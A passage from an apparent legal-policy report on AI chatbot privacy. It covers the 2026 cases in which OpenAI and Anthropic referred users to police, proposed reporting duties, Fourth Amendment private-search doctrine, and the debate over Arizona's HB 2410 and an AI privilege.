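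A full AI privilege could have changed this result by preventing the families from using the conversations to prove what OpenAI knew. The privilege would have had to survive the user's death, as attorney-client privilege does under *Swidler & Berlin*, and Van Rootselaar's estate would have had to claim it. A crime-fraud exception would cover requests for help with the attack, but not necessarily the rest of the conversations.

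### Laws that would require a report

When Sam Altman apologised to Tumbler Ridge in April, Canada had no law requiring AI companies to report threats. Solomon said OpenAI's voluntary commitments "do not go far enough". OpenAI changed its criteria voluntarily and could change them back. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants the law to require reporting. He complained to Bond that only the companies that profit from the technology examine the safety systems.

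On June 10, 2026, the Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, which contains a proposed Digital Safety Act. The act would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and to have crisis intervention protocols for self-harm, suicide and violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). Such protocols might range from showing the user a helpline number to calling the police. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of a Canadian AI safety group, said the bill's effect would depend on how the details are worked out. In The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026), British Columbia's attorney general welcomed the bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted. The bill was still before Parliament in October.

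American states began by legislating on self-harm. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts that includes referring them to a crisis service. New York has a similar law. Neither law requires a company to tell the police that a user has threatened somebody else.

The closest existing model is the federal duty to report child sexual abuse material, which expressly does not require companies to search for it. But possessing this material is itself a crime, and software can match images against a list of known files, whereas a conversation about a shooting is usually lawful and someone has to judge what the user means.

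Congress considered a broader duty in 2015, when a draft intelligence bill would have required internet companies to report any "terrorist activity" they learned of. Senator Ron Wyden blocked the bill until its sponsors dropped the provision. He argued that companies were poor judges of which posts qualified, and that the duty would give them a reason not to look for such posts. Chatbot companies would have the same incentive, and they have better technical means to avoid seeing what their users write.

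Privacy advocates have other objections to automatic reporting. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?* (2026), which features Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, calls the idea "more complicated than it sounds". Automatic reports would give the police private conversations without a judge's finding of probable cause. They might also discourage people from discussing violent thoughts that they would never act on, as Justice Clark feared warnings would do in therapy. The evidence from therapy is mixed, but users who know that software may forward a message to the police have an obvious reason not to write it.

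A legal duty to scan could make prosecutions harder. If a statute compelled a provider to search its own servers, defendants could argue that the company was acting for the government and needed a warrant under the Fourth Amendment. Canada's constitution also forbids unreasonable searches, and Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a statement on the bill's constitutional effects, lists that protection among the main rights at stake. A narrower law could avoid much of this problem by requiring a report only when human reviewers have concluded that a user poses a serious danger. That law would have covered the June 2025 account only if it specified whose conclusion counted instead of leaving that decision to OpenAI's leadership.

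## Users reported to the police by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, critics blamed OpenAI for not reporting a user. Between May and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each reported users to American authorities, and three of those cases became public in some detail.

| | Darren Zhou, Florida | San Francisco user | Lee County woman, Florida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic |
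| Threat | To kill his former girlfriend | To kill Anthropic's chief executive | To "shoot up" the sheriff's office |
| Who reviewed it | Software, then human reviewers | Anthropic's "safeguards process" | Software, then human reviewers |
| Time from message to report | Not public | Friday afternoon to Tuesday morning | Four days at most |
| What the police received | Chat logs, through the FBI | A description without the messages | At least the two messages in the arrest report |
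| Outcome | Guilty plea, eight years' probation | No arrest or charge by September 4 | Felony charge |

### Darren Zhou

Zhou was a 25-year-old analyst at Goldman Sachs in West Palm Beach. His girlfriend left him in March 2026, and after she tried to block him, he kept calling and texting her from temporary numbers. He also wrote about her to ChatGPT. Berrien's *ChatGPT Reports Man To FBI After Disturbing Threats* quotes one message: "I'm gonna kill her by the end of this month."

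The fullest account is Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article based on American press reports. It describes Zhou, an OpenAI user who planned to wait with flowers outside his ex-partner's gym and, if she refused to take him back, to shoot her and then himself. OpenAI's software flagged his chats, human reviewers read them, and the company told the FBI. The FBI passed the records to the Palm Beach County sheriff about six days before deputies arrested Zhou on May 29. Zhou had set a deadline, which would have fallen two days after the arrest if he set it in May.

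Detectives compared the chat logs with screenshots of the texts he had sent the woman and concluded that the threat was credible. According to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, he told ChatGPT that he had bought a rifle, a pistol and a shotgun, and sent his former girlfriend photographs of them. His lawyer, however, said he had no gun.

Zhou pleaded guilty in August to stalking, making a written threat and using a communications device to commit a felony. The judge withheld a formal conviction and gave him eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor. Prosecutors could probably have sustained the stalking charge without the chats, because the calls and texts were evidence of it. But his former girlfriend did not know what he was telling ChatGPT, so she could not have reported the plan.

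### A threat against Anthropic's chief executive

On a Friday afternoon in August, a Claude user wrote that he had bought an AR-15 rifle and named Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as his target. Anthropic banned him and told the San Francisco police at 9 a.m. the following Tuesday that he intended to kill its employees. The man told The San Francisco Standard, which obtained the police report, that he had been joking. Brinsa (2026) summarises the newspaper's account in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*.

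Anthropic refused to show the police the messages, citing an internal policy, according to Boguslaw in The American Prospect. The officers had to judge whether the user was joking without reading the messages. They could have sought a warrant for the chat, but most of their evidence of probable cause would have been Anthropic's summary.

The Stored Communications Act does not easily explain the refusal. The Act allowed Anthropic to hand over the messages in an emergency. Without one, even a summary was a problem, because the Act defines "contents" to include the substance of a message. Anthropic did later give the FBI the messages and user data of a man in South Korea who had threatened its headquarters, and the police found nothing dangerous, according to Radar Digital's *Threat made to Claude mobilizes FBI and South Korean police*.

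In both cases Anthropic was judging a threat against itself, and it had reasons to take such threats seriously. Days after the August messages, guards stopped a man in its lobby who said an executive would be killed. The company also told The Wall Street Journal that it tracks "concerning behavior over time" through a "person-of-interest process", so its security staff may know things about a user that are not in his chats. But a company that could be the victim has a strong incentive to report doubtful cases and little reason to worry about inconveniencing the user.

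Legal liability adds to this pressure. Law professor Eric Goldman, quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows*, had some sympathy for Anthropic because it could face "significant liability" if it stayed silent and a crime followed. He expected AI companies to report too many people as the companies became more unpopular, even though they would know that some of those people were harmless.

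### A diary that other people can read

The third case began at 5:10 a.m. on September 26, when a 30-year-old woman in Bonita Springs, Florida, told Claude she was going to shoot up the sheriff's office immediately. At 1:07 the next morning, she wrote that this was the "last chance" and that she had a new gun. *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’* (Dellinger, 2026) takes the times and wording from press coverage of her arrest report.

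Deputies detained her at home without incident. Sheriff Carmine Marceno said she later described her use of AI as a "diary". Prosecutors charged her on September 30 with making a written or electronic threat of a mass shooting or act of terrorism, and the court set her arraignment for November 2, according to *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026). The maximum sentence is 15 years.

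Her case raises the question of whether a private conversation with a chatbot can be a criminal threat, which Zhou's guilty plea left untested. WINK News' *Felony or free speech* (2022) quotes the Florida law as covering a threat sent "in any manner in which it may be viewed by another person". A prosecutor can argue that this includes Anthropic's reviewers. On that reading, the monitoring that uncovered the threat would also help make it a crime, and the same words might be lawful if typed into a system that nobody else could read.

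Her lawyer could answer that she was not trying to communicate with anyone. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that a speaker at least recklessly disregarded the risk that others would find the words threatening. That could be hard to prove if she thought of Claude as a diary, though an on-screen warning that chats are monitored would make it easier.

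What happens to a reported user also depends on the local police. WINK News consulted three legal experts, who considered the statute poorly written and short on constitutional safeguards. Marceno's office had already arrested more than 50 children under it since 2016. The San Francisco user had also claimed to have a new gun and named a target, but he was not charged. This may be because the transcript was missing, or because the law or the officers' view of him was different. Anthropic cannot assume that the police will resolve a doubtful report without an arrest.

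### More than 200 referrals

OpenAI announced on October 30 that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September. It volunteered more cases in those three months than the 146 in which governments demanded users' content during the previous six months. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no figure for earlier quarters, no breakdown by country and no number of arrests or charges. OpenAI also did not say how many conversations its staff had reviewed or how many referrals were mistaken.

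OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt "violent plots". It linked to two news reports as evidence, one about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach and the other about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil. The police allege that the farmer's chats from a two-month period included plans for murdering his son, who was eight, and for attacking police officers. OpenAI had reported him to the FBI, which alerted Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody before he was released with an electronic bracelet.

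The farmer's lawyer denies his guilt and says OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If that is right, the police could not tell whether the chatbot had suggested a violent idea, asked him to continue a story or tried to talk him out of violence. A provider that reports a conversation should send both sides of the relevant exchange.

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report every six months. The first, due in early 2027, will cover the second half of 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The company has promised "relevant data" but has not committed to publishing the missing figures.

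Anthropic reveals less than OpenAI. Its report on government requests for the second half of 2025 lists no emergency requests from the police but does not count the cases the company refers on its own initiative, according to Tom's Hardware, as cited in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). Anthropic's documents also set different standards for disclosure. The government-requests report refers to a danger of death or serious physical injury, while the privacy policy in force since September allows disclosure to prevent serious harm to people "or to property". If the Stored Communications Act applies to Claude, the Act's emergency exception would not cover a threat to property alone, such as a plan to burn an empty warehouse.

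*AI Accomplices?* (November 2026), a paper by Susan Ariel Aaronson and Michael Moreno for the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, examines what Anthropic, Baidu and Meta publish on the subject. The accompanying research record is titled *The Illusion of AI Responsibility and Violent Content*. Brinsa, who draws on the paper, complains that Anthropic's policies set out what it *may* do but not who decides, how quickly or by what threshold. OpenAI, which the paper did not cover, has described its review steps more fully, but outsiders cannot check how it applies them.

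### A thousand attackers among a billion users

Even an accurate system will flag mostly harmless people if attackers are rare. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users in a year, and 1,000 of them will attack someone and write about it beforehand. The software flags 90 percent of those 1,000 and 0.1 percent of everyone else. Human reviewers then refer 90 percent of the flagged attackers and 1 percent of the other flagged users to the police. These rates are invented because no company has published its own.

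| Stage | Would attack | Would not attack | Chance that a person at this stage would attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000 | 999,999,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Flagged by software | 900 | About 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,100 |
| Referred by reviewers | 810 | About 10,000 | About 1 in 13 |

Human review removes 99 percent of the false alarms and misses only 90 of the attackers that the software found. Even so, the police would investigate about 12 harmless people for every dangerous one. If only 100 users were going to attack, and the software and reviewers performed just as well, the ratio would be more than 120 to one.

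Employees doing the review would also read the conversations of a million people who were not going to hurt anyone. At ten minutes each, this would keep nearly 60 employees reading for eight hours every day of the year. A company could save money by raising the software's threshold, but it would then miss more attackers.

If the third quarter was typical, OpenAI's published figures amount to a little over 800 referrals a year, far fewer than the 10,800 in the example. OpenAI may have better software than the example assumes, or it may refer only the clearest cases. The 800 could include 700 people who were about to attack or only seven, and those two results would require opposite changes.

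Reviewers may wrongly refer more than the assumed 1 percent, because they read much the same text as the software, which has already picked out the messages that look most like threats. They usually cannot check whether a user owns a gun or whether the account belongs to the person it names. Futurism raises the possibility that "swatters" could pretend to be someone else and write threats so that armed police go to that person's home. The police can check more, as they did with Zhou's texts, but only if the company tells them what it knows.

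Someone who would never carry out a threat may still have committed a crime by making it, and a harasser can cause serious harm without planning an attack. A provider should therefore publish several outcomes for the people it refers to the police, including how many the police found to be dangerous, how many they charged and how many they cleared.

### When a company's search becomes the government's

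The Fourth Amendment does not stop a provider from reading a chat on its own initiative, and it lets the police look at what the provider has already seen. In *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984), FedEx employees opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder and called federal drug agents. The Supreme Court held that an agent could inspect the contents again without a warrant because the employees had already ended the owner's privacy in them.

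The police may not rely on the company's search to read more than its employees did. Deputies in Lee County could read the two messages that Anthropic's reviewers had read. If Anthropic had also sent months of chats that no employee had opened, the deputies would ordinarily have needed a warrant to read them, except in an emergency. The case against Zhou drew on two months of conversations, so this limit could have mattered at a trial.

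A private search can also count as the government's from the start. *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989) concerned federal rules that required some drug and alcohol tests of railway workers and only permitted others. The Supreme Court applied the Fourth Amendment even to the optional tests, because the government had removed legal barriers to them and made clear that it wanted railways to test and share the results. When the government's involvement is less formal, courts often ask whether it knew of the search and accepted it, and whether the searcher meant to help the police or had its own reasons.

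OpenAI and Anthropic have their own reasons to scan chats, such as avoiding lawsuits and protecting their staff. A politician's complaint that OpenAI reports too little would probably not turn its scanning into a government search, but an agreement to look for phrases the FBI supplied might.

### A duty to report and a duty to scan

The law on child sexual abuse material avoids this problem by regulating what companies do after they find such material, without requiring them to search for it. A provider that knows of apparent abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and the largest providers face fines of up to $850,000 for a first deliberate failure to do so. Federal appeals courts have held that this duty does not turn a company's voluntary scanning into a government search.

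The number of reports from voluntary scanning varies widely between companies. In 2023 Apple made 267 reports and Meta's services made more than 30 million. In the first half of 2026 OpenAI made 126,597 reports, covering 126,226 pieces of content. That is about 700 reports a day, roughly 300 times the rate of its violence referrals. Much of that difference is probably because known images are easier to recognise than threats.

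*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows how the handling of a company's report can put evidence at risk. AOL's software matched one of four images attached to a user's email to a known child abuse image. AOL sent the email unopened to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, where an analyst viewed all four attachments. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, held that the center counted as part of the government and that its analyst had searched further than AOL had. A court later admitted the evidence anyway because the investigators had acted in good faith.

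Appeals courts disagree about whether the police need a warrant to open a file that only software has examined. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits have not required one if the file matches a known image, since the match leaves almost no doubt about what the police will see. The Ninth Circuit, in *United States v. Wilson* (2021), and the Second Circuit, in *United States v. Maher* (2024), held that opening the file goes beyond the company's own search if no employee has viewed it.

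Prosecutors would have more difficulty with chats even under the more lenient rule, because a label such as "violence, high severity" could fit a threat, a joke or a chapter of a thriller. If software sent such a chat straight to the police, officers would probably need a warrant or a real emergency before reading it. Human review at the provider reduces false alarms, and it also allows the police to read what the reviewers have read without a warrant or an emergency.

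Providers' searches count as private because providers choose to do them, and a law that *required* them to scan every chat for threats would remove that choice. The government's lawyers could point out that the Supreme Court upheld the railway tests in *Skinner* as a safety measure. But in *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), the Court refused to apply that reasoning to a public hospital that tested pregnant patients for cocaine and gave the results to the police, because the immediate purpose was to gather evidence of crime. Scanning chats to report users to the police looks more like the hospital's programme than the railway tests.

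If a court agreed, a defendant like Zhou could try to keep his chats out of his trial, but the police could still have used them to warn his former girlfriend.

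## Arizona's bill and the arguments over a new AI privilege

A law making chats privileged would be a more direct way for defendants to keep them out of court. In February 2026, the Arizona House of Representatives voted 53 to 4 for such a law, *House Bill 2410* (2026). Its one operative sentence would make a person's conversation with an AI privileged if asking "a human professional" for the same advice would have been privileged.

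Alexander Kolodin, a Republican legislator and lawyer, introduced the bill in January, three weeks before Rakoff ruled against Heppner. He argued that people get the best legal or medical advice only if they can have a "full and frank conversation", even about things they may have done wrong (Sievers, 2026, *Legislature tackles AI regulation as lawmakers warn part-time session can’t keep pace*). Kolodin pointed to teenagers who discuss their mental health with chatbots, and to adults who ask ChatGPT whether something is legal. He called such chats an "open book" to anyone who might later sue the user (AZ AI Agenda, *The AI Committee Keeps Its Cool*).

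He deliberately left the details to the courts, arguing that judges can develop the law case by case, while a part-time legislature cannot keep up with AI. He compared the common law to a "self-improving super intelligence" that had been learning since the Norman Conquest.

The committee approved the bill 6-0, and the full House passed it on February 23. The Senate Judiciary Committee held it on March 11 without a vote. BillTrack50 (2026), a legislation-tracking service, lists four co-sponsors, three Republicans and a Democrat, and marks the bill as dead as of June 14. Even if enacted, the bill would not have helped Heppner, because federal courts apply federal privilege law in criminal prosecutions.

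### Three users under the bill

Suppose a woman in Phoenix asks a chatbot whether she would keep the house in a divorce, how to value her husband's pension, and whether she is wrong to leave him. She would have asked a lawyer the first question, and Arizona law would have protected that conversation. She might have asked a financial adviser the second, and that conversation ordinarily wouldn't be privileged. She could have asked a therapist, a priest or her sister the third, and of those three, only her sister could be made to repeat it. The bill gives a judge no way to choose among these people. The judge might ask whom she would have consulted, whom a sensible person would have consulted, or whom she could have afforded.

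The bill does not specify whether the chat must be secret. If a court required secrecy, as for other privileges, the woman could lose her protection by showing the chat to a friend. But the provider always has access to the chat. If that access defeated the privilege, as Rakoff thought Anthropic's did, the bill would protect almost nothing. A judge would have to disregard some of the provider's access, without guidance on whether to disregard training and human review too. AZ AI Agenda's *AI Rules, Arizona Style* described this problem in January, when the bill was new.

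Suppose a second user tells the chatbot that he will take an overdose tonight. The Arizona State Senate's *Fact Sheet for H.B. 2410* (2026) lists four existing privileges, for lawyers, doctors, clergy and behavioural health professionals. The last has an exception where a client's condition indicates "clear and imminent danger to self or others", but the fact sheet mentions no such exception for doctors. The user's message might therefore be privileged if a judge compares the chatbot to a family doctor, but not if the judge compares it to a counsellor.

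The difference would matter later if his wife's lawyer wanted the message for a custody case, but that night he needs somebody to act. A counsellor who heard him could call for help. The bill neither authorises nor forbids the provider to read his message and do the same. If the user were a 15-year-old instead, the bill also doesn't settle whether the provider may tell his parents.

The third user writes that he hit a cyclist last night and drove away. He asks what sentence he could face, and then how to have the dent repaired without leaving a record. If he asked a lawyer, the first question would be privileged, but the second would not, because the crime-fraud exception removes privilege from requests for help concealing a crime. The bill does not mention that exception, but it gives the driver only the privilege he would have had with a human lawyer, so the exception should apply to his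 AI conversation too.

It is again unclear whether the provider would have to stay silent. A lawyer generally may not report a client's past crime. If the bill did not hold the provider to the same rule, the provider could tell the police, who could then look for the car even if a jury never heard the driver's words.

Kolodin's wish to let the courts work out the details has good precedent, since Congress did the same with Rule 501. But it fits badly with his argument about frank conversation, because Arizonans might have waited years for an appeals court to decide which chats were protected.

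Justin Yentes, a supporter of the bill who works with a group of Arizona defence lawyers, worried that officials could subpoena the company behind a law firm's AI software and learn the firm's strategy. The bill might not have solved this problem. Its wording does not clearly cover a lawyer who drafts a brief with AI, because she is not seeking advice from a professional, though work-product protection already covers her.

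### The case for a privilege

The best-known advocate of an AI privilege is Sam Altman. He first floated "some version of AI privilege" in an interview with The Atlantic about a planned AI health coach, Business Insider reported. In June 2025, weeks after Wang ordered OpenAI to keep deleted chats, he posted that talking to an AI "should be like talking to a lawyer or a doctor." White (2025) quotes the post to mock it in *The “AI Privilege” Delusion*. In *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy*, Altman (2025) argued that society protects what people tell doctors and lawyers because it benefits when they can ask for help, and that the same protection should apply now that people take the same questions to AI. He said OpenAI was pressing policymakers to agree.

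Altman also said that the privilege he proposed would have exceptions, as other privileges do. OpenAI's software would look for serious misuse, and people might review threats to life, plans to harm others and dangers to society as a whole. The exceptions for lawyers determine when a lawyer may disclose what a client told her or when a court may hear it, and nobody scans all her clients' conversations to find out whether one applies. Altman's proposal would protect conversations from courts and opposing parties, but OpenAI could still monitor them.

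A second argument concerns money. In Above the Law's *AI Research Can Be Used Against Clients In Court. It Shouldn’t Be* (2026), a lawyer with more than three decades in small practice writes that she wants her clients to use AI and often relies on clients who do some of the work themselves. She favours recognising an expectation of privacy in their research. The argument is stronger for people without a lawyer, since a chatbot may be the only adviser they can afford.

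The most thorough critic is Ira Robbins, the law professor whom Rakoff quoted in *Heppner*. In *Against an AI Privilege*, he accepts that cost and stigma keep people from therapists, but argues that this calls for more services, not a rule that hides evidence. He is right that a privilege would not give anyone a therapist, but it would keep people who lack one from also lacking legal protection for what they confide. Arizona's legislators had a particular reason to care about this, because a state that sends people to AI for a divorce can hardly fault them for not confiding in a lawyer. The committee that approved HB 2410 also approved a bill to let couples without young children use AI-assisted arbitration, which its sponsor described as "simple divorce for poor people".

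### Do people say more when the law protects them?

Kolodin and Altman both argue that a privilege would encourage candour. Robbins objects that nobody has shown a privilege is necessary for that. Users already tell chatbots sensitive things without one.

Texas adopted a therapy privilege in 1979. To test its effects, Shuman and Weiner (1982) surveyed psychiatrists, patients, judges and adult students in Dallas for *The Privilege Study*. Only 27 percent of the 79 patients thought the law gave them a privilege, and 96 percent relied more on their therapist's ethics than on any statute. Eight percent said knowing of a privilege would have brought them to treatment earlier. Forty percent had kept things from their therapists, most often about sex, and the main reason seemed to be fear of the therapist's judgement. Insurance claims for psychotherapy did not rise in the law's first full year.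 However, 55 percent of the psychiatrists had not heard of the new law either, so the study may show only that a privilege has no effect when people don't know about it.

Shuman and Weiner asked 121 students what they would tell a therapist if the subject were important to their treatment. Mentioning a privilege did not significantly change the students' answers, but telling them they had no privilege made a large difference.

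| Would tell a therapist about | If a privilege applied | If no privilege applied |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding | 86% | 49% |
| Failure at work | 84% | 48% |
| Physical violence | 83% | 57% |
| Theft | 77% | 57% |
| Cheating on income tax | 76% | 59% |
| Other sexual acts | 70% | 54% |
| Sexual fantasies | 67% | 55% |
| Masturbation | 61% | 51% |
| Average | 76% | 53% |

Without privilege, the students' willingness to discuss failure at work fell almost as far as their willingness to discuss speeding, even though failure at work is not illegal. Shuman and Weiner thought that the loss of privilege mattered most for subjects with legal consequences, but the students may have been reacting more to a general loss of secrecy than to the prospect of a trial. They were also guessing what they would do, which is weaker evidence than what patients had done.

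Still, the students seem to have assumed that therapy was private until someone told them otherwise. If chatbot users make the same assumption, a privilege would do little today to make them confide more. It could become more valuable as people learn from cases like Heppner's and Zhou's that their chats are not secret.

The comparison with therapy is imperfect. Patients trusted their therapists' ethics, while a chatbot's provider has no professional code for users to trust. But patients held back mostly for fear of being judged, and many people probably worry less about being judged by a machine.

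The evidence about lawyers is thinner. In the 1980s the law professor Fred Zacharias surveyed lawyers and clients in Tompkins County, New York. *Attorney-Client Confidentiality* (Simon 2017) reports that 63 of 145 lawyers answered, and that 72 percent of those said they told clients everything was confidential without mentioning exceptions. *The Lawyer's Duty to Warn Clients About Limits on Confidentiality* (Pizzimenti 1990) reports that 42 percent of the clients believed confidentiality was absolute. It also reports that 11.8 percent of clients whose lawyers had informed them about confidentiality would withhold information, compared with 11.3 percent of the others. Zacharias cautioned that his sample was small and homogeneous, but it gives no sign that explaining the rule made clients more open.

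Simon goes further and doubts that strong confidentiality encourages candour at all. Clients volunteer helpful facts anyway, he argues, and in a civil case they often have to disclose the harmful ones in discovery. He would let lawyers speak whenever disclosure is clearly necessary to prevent "substantial injustice", but he leaves out criminal defence, where the case for secrecy is stronger. If clients open up because they overestimate their protection, the law could reduce the actual protection without making them less candid, though he does not favour misleading them. Similarly, chatbot users who overestimate their privacy are already candid, and the better argument for protecting them may be that it is unfair to use their mistake against them.

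Small effects could still matter. The California Law Revision Commission's *Attorney-Client Privilege After Client's Death* (2008), a staff memo, found the three studies of lawyers and clients inconclusive. It reported Imwinkelried's interpretation that, without a privilege, a small minority of clients would avoid lawyers and perhaps a significant minority would be less frank. Because so many people consult lawyers, even a minority could mean many lost confidences. This applies even more to a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

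A privilege with many exceptions might do less than its supporters hope. Shuman and Weiner describe a 1978 survey experiment that asked people about sensitive subjects, including frequent marijuana use. When the researchers promised absolute confidentiality, 3.1 percent refused to answer the marijuana question, compared with 7.5 percent when they made no promise and 10.6 percent when they promised confidentiality with qualifications. The qualified promise may have reminded people of a risk they had not considered. The effect appeared only on some questions, but it suggests that explaining a complicated AI privilege on a sign-up screen could make users less willing to share sensitive information.

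Quartz's *Sam Altman knows people don't want to chat a snitch* reports that OpenAI and Harvard researchers found that about 77 percent of ChatGPT conversations concerned practical guidance, writing or looking for information, and 1.9 percent of messages concerned relationships and social or emotional matters. These categories do not measure how many chats a privilege would cover, because a question about eviction, which a privilege might cover, could count as practical guidance.

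Quartz also quotes Reddit users who were alarmed by the order to keep deleted chats, but their comments don't show that they changed what they typed. Better evidence comes from the period after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of the American government's online monitoring in 2013. Researchers found that Google searches for sensitive terms and visits to Wikipedia articles about terrorism fell after the revelations. People seem to become more careful when they believe someone is watching, and a courtroom privilege would not remove that worry if the provider kept reading their chats.

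### What courts would lose

The Dallas judges' answers suggest that a new privilege would do the most damage in family court. Only five of 21 criminal judges had ever faced a dispute over what a patient told a therapist, and those disputes concerned court-ordered examinations, which were not privileged. Seven of the eight family judges had faced such a dispute, and one estimated 50 a year. Three family judges said such evidence was necessary, and four said it never was. Shuman and Weiner concluded that both supporters and opponents of the privilege had exaggerated.

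A chatbot privilege would probably exclude more evidence than a therapist's privilege does, because a chat log records every word and its date, while a therapist has only notes and an imperfect memory. The woman in Phoenix might have written about drinking while the children were in the house. Robbins would let judges protect her with redactions, protective orders and private review. Those tools limit who else sees the chat, but she fears her husband, and his lawyer would still get it.

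Robbins also thinks courts could not sort chats by purpose, because the older privileges protect particular kinds of conversation and people ask chatbots about everything. He objects to sorting "at internet scale", but judges would examine only the chats that a litigant demanded, as they already do with emails to in-house lawyers. It would be harder to divide a single conversation, like the woman's, whose purpose changes from one message to the next. The International Center for Law & Economics adds chatbots' stored memories and the records of what AI agents do to the material courts would have to sort. The agents' actions should be easier to deal with, because a privilege protects only communications. If an agent moved money out of a joint account for the woman, the transfer itself would not be privileged.

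Robbins and the Center both warn that people would put material through a chatbot to make it privileged. Existing documents should cause little trouble, since even giving them to a lawyer would not make them privileged. New material is a greater danger. A manager who would once have written a memo about a faulty product could instead discuss the fault with a chatbot and frame every message as a request for legal advice. Arizona's statutes generally count companies as "persons", so HB 2410 might have protected the manager's employer too.

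His comparison of chats with diaries is more persuasive. A confession typed into a chatbot would get more protection than the same words in a notebook. HB 2410 partly avoids this anomaly because it covers people who seek advice, which a notebook can't give. But someone who only wanted to unburden themselves to a chatbot would have no protection either, though they might need privacy just as much.

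### Duties and discipline

The main objection in Robbins's essay is that privileges protect human relationships. He writes that a calculator can do an accountant's work, but nobody proposes a privilege for calculators. A lawyer or therapist has a duty to keep a client's secrets and can lose her licence for breaking it, while an AI provider owes the user what its terms of service promise and can change those terms.

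The existing privileges are less consistent than this suggests, because not all of them require professional discipline. Spouses have a privilege for their confidences, though they hold no licence and no board disciplines them. A client can keep her privilege even if her lawyer turns out to be an impostor. Discipline still has practical value because it gives a lawyer's client reason to expect confidentiality outside the courtroom as well, which a chatbot user with only a courtroom privilege would lack.

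A legislature could close much of that gap. Robbins proposes statutes for sensitive uses such as crisis support, with limits on what companies collect and keep, independent audits and remedies for users. He offers these statutes as an alternative to a privilege, which he opposes mainly because enforceable duties are lacking. But the statutes would also create many of those duties.

### When the provider is the defendant

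Robbins predicts that an AI privilege would mainly protect the companies. This worry has a basis in real cases, since The New York Times and the Tumbler Ridge families both wanted users' chats as evidence against OpenAI. Peter Swire, a privacy scholar at Georgia Tech, told Quartz that companies "always prefer to have rules that shield them from liability".

The privilege would presumably belong to the user, as the International Center for Law & Economics assumes, so a user who sues a provider over her own chats could waive it, but a copyright owner or someone the user has injured could not. However, the users in the Times sample had nobody to claim a privilege for them, and the Center asks whether providers should have to claim it.

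Both problems can be solved by letting someone else claim the privilege for an absent user. The provider could do this if it only holds records sought in someone else's lawsuit. If the provider is itself accused of wrongdoing, a court-appointed independent lawyer should decide whether to claim the privilege, because the company's interest in secrecy may have nothing to do with the user's.

The Center also finds it hard to defend a rule that keeps chats from judges while letting the provider use them for training or advertising. It suggests that a credible privilege might require that providers be unable, or forbidden, to read protected chats. The strictest version of that condition would rule out Altman's exceptions for misuse monitoring.

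### A privilege for declared services

Swire would consider a privilege that applies only where there is a "clear announcement" that the chatbot is acting as a lawyer or doctor. He calls this a "very different proposal" from treating every chat like a psychiatric session. Mayu Tobin-Miyaji of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an advocacy group, told Quartz that protection might extend to vetted models supervised by licensed professionals.

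Privileged chats would be easier to tell from others if they took place in a declared legal service. The woman in Phoenix would open that service to ask about her house and know that her other chats had no protection. The state could impose professional duties on the service before granting the privilege. Robbins calls a "legal mode" or "therapy mode" brittle because people would relabel their conversations to gain protection. They would certainly try, but a judge could require both a declared service and a real request for advice. The crime-fraud exception would still apply to the driver who wanted to hide the dent.

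A more serious weakness is that the people who most need help may never reach the declared service, because someone in despair is likely to type into whatever chatbot is already open. Providers may also refuse to make the declaration. Claude told prosecutors that it was not a lawyer, and a company that declared its chatbot to be one would invite malpractice claims and charges of practising law without a licence.

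For therapy, the announcement may itself be illegal. Illinois, Nevada and Utah bar AI from providing therapy independently and allow limited uses under disclosure and privacy conditions, according to MultiState's *State AI Chatbot Regulation Tackles Disclosure and Safety in 2026*. On the day the Arizona committee approved HB 2410, it also approved a bill on children's use of chatbots which, as introduced, would have stopped companies from marketing them as professional mental health care. Together, the two bills could have given a teenager's chat the same privilege as a conversation with a therapist, even though the company could not have called its product a therapist.

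A health chatbot run by a hospital avoids some of these difficulties, because a licensed professional can supervise it. But the patient would still need a privilege under state or federal evidence law to keep the conversations out of court. The Center points out that HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy, covers only certain organisations and lets them disclose records under court orders and some subpoenas.

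### Rules for companies instead

The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 chatbot-specific bills that state legislators introduced in 2026. Much of this legislation regulates what companies do, as Robbins recommends, instead of giving users a right to withhold evidence. EPIC supports a New Jersey bill that combines privacy safeguards with a way for people to hold companies liable for harm. A committee of the New York City Bar Association would have judges decide privilege by applying existing principles to the facts of each case.

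Privacy rules, unlike a privilege, can limit how long a company keeps the suicidal man's messages, stop it from selling them to advertisers and punish it for falsely calling them confidential. But they do little to keep chats from an opponent in a lawsuit. The husband's lawyer in Phoenix can demand the conversation from the woman herself, so he does not need the company's copy.

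## Can a conversation be both monitored and privileged?

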